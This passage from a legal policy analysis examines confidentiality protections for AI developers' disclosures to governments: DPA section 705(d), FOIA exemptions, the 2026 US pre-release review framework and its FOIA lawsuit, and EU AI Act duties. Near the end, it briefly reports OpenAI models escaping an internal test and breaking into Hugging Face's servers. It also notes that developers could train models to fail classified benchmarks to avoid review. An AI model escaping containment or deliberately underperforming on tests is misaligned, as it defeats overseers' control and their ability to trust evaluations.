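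BIS asked the public to comment by 11 October 2024. Commenters had to do more to keep information confidential than survey respondents would have. They had to mark confidential pages, name the legal authority for withholding them and supply a public version. BIS would publish any electronic file whose name did not begin with the required letters. It encouraged companies to black out text on paper and scan the page, because readers might be able to recover text beneath a digital redaction.

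President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports, but the power to collect them remained because it came from the DPA and Executive Order 13603 of 2012, which delegated the act's powers to agencies. A later administration could send out another survey without new legislation, provided the DPA was still in force. The confidentiality rule still covered the answers BIS already held, because it is part of the statute.

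### Section 705(d), clause by clause

Section 705(d) (50 U.S.C. 4555(d)) protects information obtained under section 705 if the President deems it confidential or the person who supplied it asks for confidential treatment. In its 2024 notice, BIS relied on an existing regulation, 15 CFR 702.3, under which it would treat everything submitted under the new rule as confidential. It also described answers to its industry surveys generally as business confidential.

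A company would still be wise to make its own request. BIS can rewrite its regulation or decide that a category of information no longer deserves protection, but it cannot withdraw a request that Larkfield has made. The statute sets no test for the request, so Larkfield would not need to show that its cluster's address is commercial, that it keeps the address private or that publication would hurt its business. On these points, section 705(d) is much easier to satisfy than Exemption 4.

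The protection depends on how the government got the information. Section 705(d) covers what BIS obtains "under this section", so it would cover Larkfield's answers to a mandatory survey. It would probably not cover a voluntary briefing by Larkfield's engineers, or chip-purchase figures that BIS found in an export filing. A Federal Trade Commission statute expressly covers material a company volunteers to avoid a compulsory demand. A developer on friendly terms with BIS might therefore prefer to receive a formal order. The developer would also have a reason not to challenge the survey's legality. If section 705 gave BIS no power to ask the questions, a requester could argue that BIS had not obtained the answers under that section.

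Protected information "shall not be published or disclosed" unless the President determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". This is a demanding standard, and it isn't met just because the public would find the information useful or because publishing it would do the country no harm.

The act defines national defense broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, which makes the standard easier to meet than it looks. If some of the programs in which Larkfield's model found exploitable flaws ran power stations, an official could reasonably decide that the operators needed to see the results. Publishing Larkfield's filtering rules would be much harder to justify on the same ground.

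The President may not have to decide personally whether to lift secrecy. Executive Order 13603 delegates most of the powers in this part of the act to the heads of agencies that carry out its programs, and lets them delegate those powers further. The order makes some exceptions, including foreign-investment reviews, but section 705 isn't among them. BIS explained that its power to collect information had been delegated from the President through the Commerce Department. The power to lift secrecy appears to have been delegated the same way, so although the statute names the President, a senior Commerce official may make the decision. Section 705(d) doesn't require that official to warn the company, hear its objections or give written reasons, and the company might at most claim compensation afterwards.

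Anyone who willfully breaks the secrecy rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. A company's staff face the same maximum penalties for willfully refusing to answer. The prison term is a real threat to an official tempted to leak, but the fine is tiny compared with what a laboratory would pay for a competitor's training methods. An official who sends the file to the wrong address by mistake commits no crime under this section, because the act must be willful.

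### What section 705(d) leaves out

Section 705(d) does not limit what the government may do with a report. BIS also enforces export controls, and the subsection would not stop it from comparing Larkfield's 100,000 chips with the quantity its suppliers declared. The Pentagon could use the training schedule to work out when the cluster would be free, and then use the DPA's priority powers to demand time on it.

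Whether BIS may pass the report to the Pentagon depends on the meaning of "disclosed", which the act does not define. Larkfield could argue that giving a document to another department discloses it, since the text makes no exception for other agencies. BIS has a good counterargument because it conducts many of these surveys at the request of other agencies and sometimes adds questions for them, which would make little sense if it could not share the answers. Congress also regularly reviews and extends the DPA and has not added language against the practice.

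The secrecy rules for the national census are stricter. The Census Bureau, which is also part of the Commerce Department, may use a company's answers only for statistical purposes. Only sworn staff may examine individual returns, and the bureau may not publish figures that identify a particular business. A similar law for AI training disclosures would reassure developers but prevent the government from acting on what they disclosed. If BIS learned that Larkfield had left outgoing traffic unlimited at its backup site, it could count the company in a table of firms with weak security, but could not ask the Department of Homeland Security to help fix the problem.

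Section 705(d) also does not address averages and totals. By contrast, the Food Security Act of 1985, which protects farm data, lifts its protection once officials have put the information into a statistical form that does not identify the supplier. BIS would have to decide when a total disclosed a company's answer. If it announced that five companies had together performed 2×10^27 operations in a year, each could subtract its own contribution and learn the total for the other four. If only two companies had reported, each could calculate the other's exact figure.

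The subsection sets no standard for encryption, staff access or deletion. Section 705 allows BIS officials to inspect books, records and premises, so BIS could hold less information itself. Officials could read Larkfield's description of its weight security at the company's office and take away only a short assessment. A thief who broke into the BIS network would then find much less. A FOIA requester would also get much less, because FOIA generally covers only records that an agency has. But BIS could not easily return to the details later, for example after a theft. The 2024 proposal instead asked companies to submit written answers.

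### Does it satisfy Exemption 3?

The hardest question about section 705(d) is whether it qualifies under Exemption 3. If it does not, BIS must justify withholding each field of Larkfield's report under Exemption 4, no matter how firmly it promised confidentiality.

The wording of Section 705(d) gives BIS a reasonable case under Exemption 3. The section deals explicitly with disclosure, as the exemption requires. Once a company has asked for confidentiality, officials must withhold the information unless someone makes the national-defense determination.

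However, *American Jewish Congress v. Kreps* (1978) is a serious precedent on the other side. The American Jewish Congress wanted reports that American exporters had filed with the Commerce Department about requests to join the Arab boycott of Israel, and the D.C. Circuit considered whether a secrecy clause in the Export Administration Act of 1969 protected them. The clause covered information that officials deemed confidential, or for which the supplier had requested confidential treatment, unless the head of the agency found that withholding it was contrary to "the national interest". Section 705(d) has almost the same text, apart from the phrase "the national interest" and the choice of official. The court held that the clause did not qualify under Exemption 3, which is for cases where Congress itself has identified a danger in releasing particular information. The court thought that a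 test as vague as the national interest left the real decision to officials.

BIS could try to distinguish that case by pointing out that "national defense" is narrower than "national interest" and that the DPA defines it. The difference is real but may not be enough, because the definition is broad and describes the programs the act supports without identifying which facts would be dangerous to publish. The protection also covers anything the government can collect under section 705, from a headcount to a missile design.

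Judges have accepted an override like this one where Congress was more specific about the records. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) includes a law on the declarations that exporters file with their shipments. The Commerce Secretary can lift that law's protection by finding it contrary to the national interest, yet federal judges in Washington and New York accepted the statute under Exemption 3 in 1987 and 1993. The likely difference is that it names one type of document. The list also includes laws that conceal the locations of archaeological sites and vulnerable caves, which Congress has protected more clearly than the locations of computing clusters.

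Other entries on the list help BIS more. The D.C. Circuit has accepted a tariff law that protects information the submitter designates as proprietary, and a New York judge has accepted a law on information submitted in confidence for trade negotiations. So the fact that a company's own request can trigger secrecy under section 705(d) is not fatal. The problems are that the section's subject is broad and its override is loose.

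A statute that qualifies under Exemption 3 protects only the information its text covers. Before the *Argus Leader* dispute reached the Supreme Court under Exemption 4, the Agriculture Department had tried to withhold the grocery stores' food-stamp figures under Exemption 3, citing a law that protects information stores submit when they apply to join the program. The Eighth Circuit ruled in 2014 that the law did not cover the figures because the stores had not submitted them. BIS could face the same problem if it obtained Larkfield's compute total from a cloud provider's voluntary report.

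The current export-control law, 50 U.S.C. 4820(h), enacted in 2018, is a better model. Congress had already replaced the failed clause after the 1978 decision, and the 2018 law goes further by listing the kinds of information that the Commerce Department must withhold, such as license applications and investigation records. It also cites Exemption 3 by section number, as the 2009 citation rule requires. The Secretary can still release information in the national interest, but the list should overcome the objection to the earlier clause because Congress itself chose what to withhold.

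BIS administers both laws, so similar facts could receive different protection. If Larkfield applied for a license to ship chips to a foreign data center, the export-control statute would cover the application. If it reported the same number of chips in an industry survey, the bureau would have to rely on the weaker wording of section 705(d).

Section 705(d) could still help BIS under Exemption 4. It would remove the bureau's usual discretion to release exempt records, and BIS might not have to prove foreseeable harm under the 2016 act. Section 705(d) would therefore make Larkfield's filtering rules and training compute safer from disclosure, even if a court ruled that the subsection does not qualify under Exemption 3. The promise in the BIS notice would also help in courts that look for an assurance of privacy.

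This would do little for information that may not be commercial at all, such as the cluster's address.

### What happens when the act expires

The DPA expires unless Congress extends it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950, by the Congressional Research Service's count. The act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, and again from October to November 2025. A few sections are permanent, including the one on foreign-investment reviews, but Section 705 is not.

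The act expired on 30 September 2025, and in November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026. The annual defense bill then moved the date to 30 September 2026, according to an update of the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In September 2026 the President signed a stopgap spending law that runs to 11 December, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The law extends the DPA for the same period, according to *Division A*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary. At the beginning of December, the statute protecting the 2024 survey answers was therefore still in force but due to expire on the 11th.

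The DPA Modernization Act, H.R. 7688, now before Congress, would provide a longer extension, keeping the DPA in force until 30 September 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April 2026, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

If the act expired, the information BIS has already collected would not automatically lose its protection. Section 705(a) allows the President to gather information while the act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". Under this wording, if the act expired on 11 December 2026, BIS could continue to demand reports until December 2028. Congress is unlikely to have meant officials to collect confidential answers for two years with no duty to protect them, so the better reading is that the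 secrecy rule lasts at least as long as the power to collect. On that reading, the 2024 answers remained protected throughout the lapse of October and November 2025.

This reading isn't certain, because the two-year extension appears only in the subsection on gathering information, while the expiry clause applies to all of section 705. An official charged with leaking during a lapse would argue that the offense no longer existed, and courts tend to resolve such doubts in the defendant's favor. That defense would not cover leaks made before the lapse, because a general federal statute preserves liability for offenses committed while a temporary law was in force.

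The act also does not clearly protect old answers after the two years end. The secrecy rule has no end date of its own, and "information obtained under this section" could easily describe a report that BIS collected years earlier. But a requester could argue that an expired statute cannot exempt anything from FOIA. The courts that protected export-license applications during lapses relied on executive orders that had kept the old secrecy rule in force, and BIS would need something similar. The law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* cites a clause that lets agencies keep carrying out existing contracts after the act ends. That clause covers a supplier's Pentagon order but not a compulsory survey, which is not a contract.

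If every protection in the DPA fell away, Larkfield would have to rely on Exemption 4 and the Trade Secrets Act.

The DPA's lapse in 2025 also gave requesters a new argument. The 2009 citation rule requires newer statutes to cite Exemption 3, and section 705(d) does not. A requester could claim that the rule applies because Congress enacted the DPA afresh when it revived the act in November 2025. BIS would answer that Congress only changed an expiry date and that the words of section 705(d) are decades old. BIS would probably win, since otherwise a six-week delay in Congress would have stripped protection from every survey answer the bureau holds. Congress could settle the question by adding the citation when it next extends the act. It could address the 1978 decision at the same time by listing the kinds of AI information it wants to keep secret.

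## The 2026 US voluntary framework and the lawsuit over its records

The Trump administration replaced Biden's compulsory reports with a voluntary program, in which developers let the government test their most capable models before release. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), promises these developers confidentiality but gives them no right to it. The Defense Production Act's secrecy rule probably doesn't protect their disclosures, because it covers only what officials obtain under that act. When a nonprofit sued for the program's records, the government withheld the program's rules and the names of the organizations that got early access to models.

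### What the order offers developers

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process to measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer that joins can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive it. The developer also helps officials choose those partners, which get the model early so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

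Larkfield would therefore hand over something different from the report BIS wanted in 2024. The order does not cover training compute, chip counts or data sources. But with 30 days of access, government testers could produce their own red-team results, which might be worse than Larkfield's 1 in 40. To help choose partners, Larkfield might also have to tell officials who its customers are.

The order does not specify what form the access takes. If the testers send queries to a model on Larkfield's own servers, the weights never leave the company, and nobody can steal them from the government or request them under FOIA. If the NSA runs a copy on classified computers, Larkfield cannot see what happens to it.

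Section 3(b)(ii) makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality and nondisclosure, computer security, insider risk, permitted uses and intellectual property. The insider-risk requirements would presumably guard against theft or leaks by the government's own staff and contractors. Limits on use could stop an agency from using the model for anything but testing. As written, this goes further than section 705(d) of the DPA, which covers neither insider risk nor permitted uses. However, the order does not define "appropriate" or name anyone to decide what it means.

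Under section 5(c), the order creates no right enforceable against the United States, its agencies or its employees. Presidents routinely put this clause in executive orders, but it matters here because the order contains a promise to private companies. If an NSA contractor copied Larkfield's model, the company could not sue for breach of section 3(b)(ii). A later president could also revoke the order in a day, as Trump did with Biden's. Larkfield would have to rely on a contract with the agency and on existing statutes.

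A contract could settle many details that the order leaves vague. It could specify where the model runs, limit access to named testers, require the agency to delete its copy on the thirtieth day and forbid officials from training another model on the outputs. The contract could not override FOIA, because an agency cannot promise to withhold records that no exemption covers. But a written promise of confidentiality would help the agency prove that Larkfield supplied the information under an assurance of privacy.

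The contract terms Larkfield could get depend on its bargaining power. Ten days after Trump signed the order, BIS gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an export-control directive, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026). The directive led to a worldwide suspension of access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The government then let a group of undisclosed trusted partners use Mythos 5 before BIS lifted the controls on 30 June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that the order invokes no statute that could support a compulsory scheme and predicted that courts would quickly block one. Both could be right, because a developer worried about another such directive may accept weak confidentiality terms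 from an agency that has no legal power to demand access.

### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

In August 2024, well before the order, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements letting the US AI Safety Institute test their major models before and after release. The institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory.

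Congress has written a secrecy rule for federal laboratories that do research with companies, and it would suit these tests well. The rule, in 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), forbids a laboratory to disclose trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from its partner in a "cooperative research and development agreement". It uses the definitions in Exemption 4, so it protects little additional information, but it takes away the agency's choice to publish.

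The rule also lets the laboratory protect information from the joint work for up to five years, if that information would have been confidential had it come from the company. This could close the gap in Exemption 4 that the hearing-aid case exposed. If CAISI found that attackers could still exploit 3 of the 40 test programs, it could withhold that figure even though its own staff had produced it. Five years is longer than the commercial life of most AI models. But the protection is optional, so Larkfield would want CAISI to commit to it in writing.

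The rule may or may not cover the testing agreements. The statute defines a cooperative agreement broadly, as one in which a federal laboratory and an outside party both contribute resources, such as staff or equipment, to specified research or development. CAISI contributes testers and the developer contributes a model, which seems to fit. A requester could argue that measuring a nearly finished product is not research. NIST also called the 2024 agreements memoranda of understanding, although it used formal cooperative research agreements for the members of its AI safety consortium. A judge might conclude that NIST deliberately chose not to use that kind of agreement for the testing.

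A developer could remove most of this doubt by insisting on a formal cooperative agreement that cites the statute. NIST could sign one, but a White House policy office couldn't, because it isn't a federal laboratory.

CAISI used to publish some of its test findings. In a June letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Ted Budd asked about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop. Under the order, the NSA's assessments come from a classified process, so the government could withhold them under Exemption 1 without proving that they are commercial. That would keep the results from Larkfield's competitors, but Larkfield might not see them either, because officials share them with developers only "as appropriate" under the order.

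### Protect Democracy's lawsuit

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the framework was finished. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The official did not say it was classified, but said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

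Four days later Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, sent FOIA requests to BIS, the Treasury, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates federal cybersecurity policy. FOIA doesn't cover White House staff whose only job is to advise the President, but OSTP has FOIA regulations and ONCD (2026) had proposed its own in March.

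Protect Democracy's *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) asked for the framework's full text, the companies involved and the legal authority for it. It also asked for the participants, terms and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration launched in July under the same order. Protect Democracy wanted fast processing, partly because new models were going through the review every few weeks.

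FOIA gives an agency ten days to decide whether to speed up a request. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), ONCD replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy treated this as a refusal and appealed. By 1 September, when Protect Democracy sued all four agencies in the federal district court in Washington, the other three had not addressed the substance of the requests. In its motion, Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to order complete searches by 15 September and release of the records by the end of the month, along with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and names the exemption the agency relies on.

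OSTP soon sent 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. The AI critic Gary Marcus received a copy and joked in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) that perhaps the mostly blank pages were the policy. He found little in them beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions, OSTP head Michael Kratsios and US chief technology officer Ethan Klein.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report that narrowed the request. Protect Democracy still wanted the framework's text, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the legal authority for both and the identities of the trusted partners, but it no longer asked for the identity of every company that had joined or considered joining.

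ONCD replied for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and withheld them all. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement in September. Protect Democracy's lead counsel had told Marcus to expect a deal on a production schedule. If the agreement only set a schedule, the government had promised to answer by a certain date but could still claim exemptions.

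A week later, the AI news site Bot Mutiny summarized the letter and the index in *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the records.

| Withheld records | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
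| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could have early access | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists nothing described as GOLD EAGLE's terms of participation. The terms may be in the files of the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, which helped launch the clearinghouse but which Protect Democracy did not sue.

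### The seven-page framework

The government's strongest argument for withholding the framework itself is Exemption 1, which protects properly classified records, because judges seldom overrule officials on national security. ONCD wrote that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security", wording close to the test for Top Secret information.

This is hard to reconcile with what the White House official said in August. The order calls for a classified benchmarking process but does not describe the framework as classified, and officials have shown the framework to selected companies. The government could have classified it later. The rules allow officials to classify a record after a FOIA request arrives if a senior official takes personal responsibility and reviews each document separately. The government could also argue that an anonymous remark to reporters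 does not bind it. A judge would still want a sworn explanation of when and why the framework was classified.

Even a valid classification might not justify withholding all seven pages. If the framework mentioned a secret threshold on one page and described an ordinary application procedure on the next, FOIA would require ONCD to black out the threshold and release the procedure, unless the two were too closely mixed to separate. ONCD says it cannot separate any of the text for release. Protect Democracy has told the court that it doesn't want the benchmarks or the thresholds, so redacting them would remove nothing it wants.

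Exemption 5 covers internal government records that would be privileged in a lawsuit, such as legal advice and discussions before a decision. It looks like a weak basis for withholding a framework that the White House has described as finished. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that an agency cannot use the privilege for internal discussion to hide the policies it applies. An agency also usually loses that privilege when it voluntarily shares a document with outsiders. The government's best answer is that the text is still changing. *The Daily Signal*, a conservative news site, reported that defenders of the secrecy had given this reason.

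An agency can invoke the President's executive privilege for certain White House communications in its files. The policy analyst Sam Hammond, who filed a separate FOIA request, was therefore too sweeping when he told The Daily Signal (*SCOOP*, 2026) that ONCD and the other agencies have no executive privilege. Still, it would be odd to treat a program's operating rules as confidential advice to the President when AI companies have already read them.

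Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order much better. The draft dates from nine days before Trump signed the final version and includes a discussion between ONCD and the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, about legal authorities. Protect Democracy will probably not get it. But ONCD cited this draft as the record that covers the legal authority for both programs. If the four agencies have no other record, they are running the framework without a final document that identifies its legal authority.

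### The names of the trusted partners

The other 28 records are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI labs which organizations could have a covered model before its release. ONCD's justification is that it derived the names from confidential customer lists the labs had submitted for national security purposes. Some of the messages are older than the framework. The earliest is from 25 June, before BIS lifted its controls on Mythos 5.

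Exemption 4 gives the government a respectable argument. According to FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 4*, the D.C. Circuit's definition of a trade secret excludes customer lists, so the government must show that the names are confidential commercial information. The Ninth Circuit has described customer lists as commercial. The D.C. Circuit, whose rulings bind the judge in this case, left open in *CREW* whether a supplier's name is commercial, but a company's customer list is closely tied to its trade. The government can also easily explain the harm, since a rival lab could use the list to approach the same customers.

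Protect Democracy can answer that the messages record the government's choices. Suppose Larkfield submitted the names of 200 customers and officials approved 30. Larkfield supplied the names, but the information that 30 were approved came from the government. Courts treat an agency's summary of a company's information as coming from the company, but they might not treat the agency's own decision that way, particularly one that gives some businesses a head start over others.

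The judge could also look at each name separately. A bank that has announced its early access to a model no longer has a secret to protect, and neither does the lab if it confirmed the announcement. ONCD would also have to show why it could not black out the names and release the rest of each message, such as the date, the conditions of access and the reasons for approval.

Some partners may be attractive targets for hackers who want to steal an unreleased model. This security risk is a good reason for caution, but it is weak evidence that a partner's name is commercial. The risk fits better under Exemption 1, if officials properly classified the names.

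### The 2015 information-sharing act

For the framework and the partner messages, the government also relies on Exemption 3 and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 information-sharing act). Congress passed this law to encourage companies to warn each other and the government about cyberattacks. A company that follows the law's procedures is protected from lawsuits over the sharing and keeps any trade secret rights in what it shares. Officials may use the information only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity and certain serious crimes, and generally cannot use it to regulate the company's lawful activities.

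The act's FOIA clause is much stronger than section 705(d) of the DPA. Officials must withhold the protected information "without discretion", and the clause cites Exemption 3 by its section number, which satisfies the 2009 citation rule. For any record the act covers, the government can avoid the arguments about commerce, and probably those about harm, that arise under Exemption 4.

However, the clause covers only two kinds of information that a company shares with the government. A "cyber threat indicator" is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as a software vulnerability or a method of defeating a security control. A "defensive measure" is a technique, device or procedure that detects, prevents or reduces a threat to an information system.

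GOLD EAGLE's ordinary work fits these definitions well. If Larkfield's model found flaws in 9 programs and the company reported them to the clearinghouse, each flaw would be a cyber threat indicator. The act would also cover some of Larkfield's 2024-style report if the company shared it voluntarily for a cybersecurity purpose. The missing limit on outgoing traffic at the backup site is a vulnerability, and the two approvals for moving the weights are a defensive measure. The attack that still works against the safeguards may count as a way to defeat a security control. The act would protect the security description more reliably than Exemption 4 does, but it would not protect Larkfield's training compute, chip count or filtering rules.

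A customer list fits the act's definitions poorly. The labs may have submitted their lists for a cybersecurity purpose, as the act requires, since the government wanted to choose organizations that could use the models for defense. But the act also protects only certain kinds of information, and a customer's name doesn't describe or stop a threat. The government might argue that giving a power company early access to a model is itself a defensive measure, and that the name is part of it. This would stretch the definition considerably, because a defensive measure must be applied to an information system. If a list also recorded which weaknesses each customer wanted the model to look for, the act could protect those entries.

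The argument is weaker still for the framework. Officials wrote it, so no company shared it with the government, even if developers suggested some of the wording. A list of steps for submitting a model is also not a threat indicator. The government may have a better explanation than the short index entries, and agencies often add detailed sworn statements later in a case. But Exemption 3 is the government's least convincing ground for withholding the framework, based on what it has disclosed so far.

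The act is also temporary. It lapsed for about six weeks in the fall of 2025, and Congress has since extended it twice, most recently to 30 September 2026. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, a senior official admitted when GOLD EAGLE began that without another extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate passed a stopgap spending bill that ran to 11 December and extended the act for the same period. The House version ran only to 4 December and did not extend the act. The stopgap the President signed in September has the Senate's end date, so it probably includes the Senate's extension too. If so, the act expires on 11 December, the same day as the DPA.

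An expiry would do less damage here than under the DPA, because the act's sunset clause, 6 U.S.C. 1510, keeps its rules in force for information the government obtained before the end date. All 28 messages date from before 30 September, so the government's argument about them doesn't depend on the renewal. But companies would lose both the guaranteed secrecy and the protection from lawsuits for vulnerabilities they report after an expiry, and their lawyers might tell them to stop reporting.

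GOLD EAGLE had already shrunk by then. In September, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) described it as relying on VINCE, a platform for reporting software flaws, instead of the broader system the White House had announced. The firm also noted that a single platform holding many undisclosed flaws could become a target.

### Company secrets and government rules

The lawsuit concerns both companies' information and the government's rules, and the arguments for secrecy apply differently to each. Larkfield may stop cooperating if officials publish its test results or customer list, but it loses no trade secret if they publish the procedure for submitting a model. Publishing the rules might persuade more developers to join, because the seven-page framework may contain the confidentiality terms required by section 3(b)(ii). A developer that has not seen the framework cannot know what protection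 it would receive.

On 9 September, 28 organizations asked the President to publish the framework, in a letter led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories included the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, which campaigns for smaller government. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some portions, but insisted that it release the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The groups argued that showing the framework only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source labs at a disadvantage and could let the biggest firms shape the rules in their own favor. They also wanted Congress to see the framework before writing a law on the same subject.

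In early August, outsiders could learn little about the framework for themselves, and press reports conflicted. After a White House meeting with large technology companies, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the framework would exempt lower-cost "open" models. *The Daily Signal* reported the same day that the administration was considering extending the framework to those models. A small lab that planned to release an open model could not tell whether the review would apply. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered and whether a developer that joined could also share a model with foreign governments.

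Protect Democracy contrasted the government's silence with how AI companies and researchers had handled a recent failure. In July, OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research groups published their own analysis. Protect Democracy argued that evaluators now working on the problem cannot tell whether the government's review tests for it. This is a good reason to publish the general subjects of the tests, but it doesn't require publishing the tests themselves.

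The administration's defenders have cited national security and the fact that the document is still changing. The security argument is strong for the benchmarks. A developer that knew the exact questions could train a model to fail them to avoid the review, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry the United States most. The security argument is much weaker for the procedure. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a pro-technology think tank, accepted that the benchmarks might need to stay classified but saw "no good reason to hide how the program works". As for the changes, agencies often publish guidance and revise it later. Early publication might make officials slower to correct mistakes, but companies already have to follow the current version.

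Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggested that officials keep the red-team benchmarks classified but publish a simple test, based on compute or capability, so that developers would know whether to expect a review. In August, a U.S. Senate (2026) letter asked the administration to explain its policy on access to models in an unclassified reply, with a classified annex if necessary.

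The trusted partners' names are the hardest to classify as public or confidential, because each one identifies a lab's customer and also reflects a government decision. The government could publish its selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry without naming anyone, if each industry had enough partners to hide individual companies. It could also release the names once the model is on general sale. A rival could still use the list to find customers, but hackers would have less reason to attack a partner to get a model that anyone can buy.

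## The EU AI Act's confidentiality article

The AI Act requires developers that sell powerful models in the European Union to give the AI Office much of the information BIS wanted in 2024 and, on demand, access to the model itself. Article 78 requires everyone who receives this material to keep it confidential. Unlike section 705(d) of the DPA, it also limits what officials may ask for and how long they may keep it. But the EU's public-access law still applies to a model's file, so the Commission needs a lawful reason each time it refuses a request for access to it.

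### What developers must hand over

| Article | What the developer supplies | When |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | Notice that a model's training compute exceeds 10^25 operations | Within two weeks |
| 53 | Technical documentation | On request |
| 55 | Reports of serious incidents, and proof of testing, risk reduction and security | Incidents without undue delay |
| 91 | Anything else needed to check compliance | On request |
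| 92 | Access to the model, including source code | On request, if documents are not enough or the model may pose a systemic risk |

The Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. The two weeks start when the model passes the threshold or the developer learns that it will, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these models. Larkfield's cluster, averaging 8×10^19 operations per second, would pass 10^25 about 35 hours into the run. Its managers would have known this when they planned the run, so the notice could fall due before training started. The threshold is a tenth of the one BIS proposed, so a model just below the American threshold could still be well above the European one.

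A developer may argue in its notice that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones and should not count as a systemic risk. The developer would have to volunteer more evidence about the model to win that argument.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text from July 2026, requires developers to keep the Annex XI documentation up to date but to supply it only when the AI Office or a national authority asks. Until then, the company keeps the file, so no one can obtain it from the AI Office through theft or a public-records request.

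Annex XI does not cover the security of the model's weights, but the AI Office can still ask about it. Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Under Article 91, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*, the Commission may demand any additional information it needs to assess compliance.

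The European Commission's *Article 92* goes furthest, allowing the AI Office to conduct its own evaluation of a model and to request access through an API (an interface for sending queries to the model) or by other technical means, "including source code". Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, issued in July 2026, this access may extend to the weights, the servers that host the model and tools to inspect and change the model's state while it runs, up to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act*. By comparison, the maximum fine for ignoring a DPA survey is $10,000.

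The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, gave the AI Office further powers when it took effect on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). The AI Office now supervises most products that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff (Council of the EU, 2026). They may use what they collect this way only for the purposes of the AI Act, a limit that the DPA lacks.

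### The summary that must be public

Developers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes three tiers of disclosure, in which regulators get the most detail, companies that build on the model get less, and the public gets only the summary. The summary is mainly meant to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights. Under a recital to the Act, it should be "generally comprehensive" without being technically detailed.

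Under the Commission's 2025 template, a large developer must list the top tenth of the web domains it copied, by amount of content taken. For licensed data, it must state only whether it has licensing deals and what kind of content they cover. Larkfield would therefore have to publish the main sources of its web crawl and could no longer call them secret. It could withhold the names of its two news archives and describe the scanned books in general terms. Its filtering rules and the exact share of each source would stay in the confidential file.

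Margoni and King think the template requires too little detail. It leaves many choices to developers, relies on narrative description and makes individual datasets hard to identify, so an author may not be able to tell from the summary whether Larkfield used a particular book. They also doubt that trade secret law prevents more detailed disclosure, because its tests suit well-defined know-how better than a vast collection of text from public sources. That argument is persuasive for a web crawl, but less so for the proportions in which Larkfield mixed its data, which are a kind of recipe.

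### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

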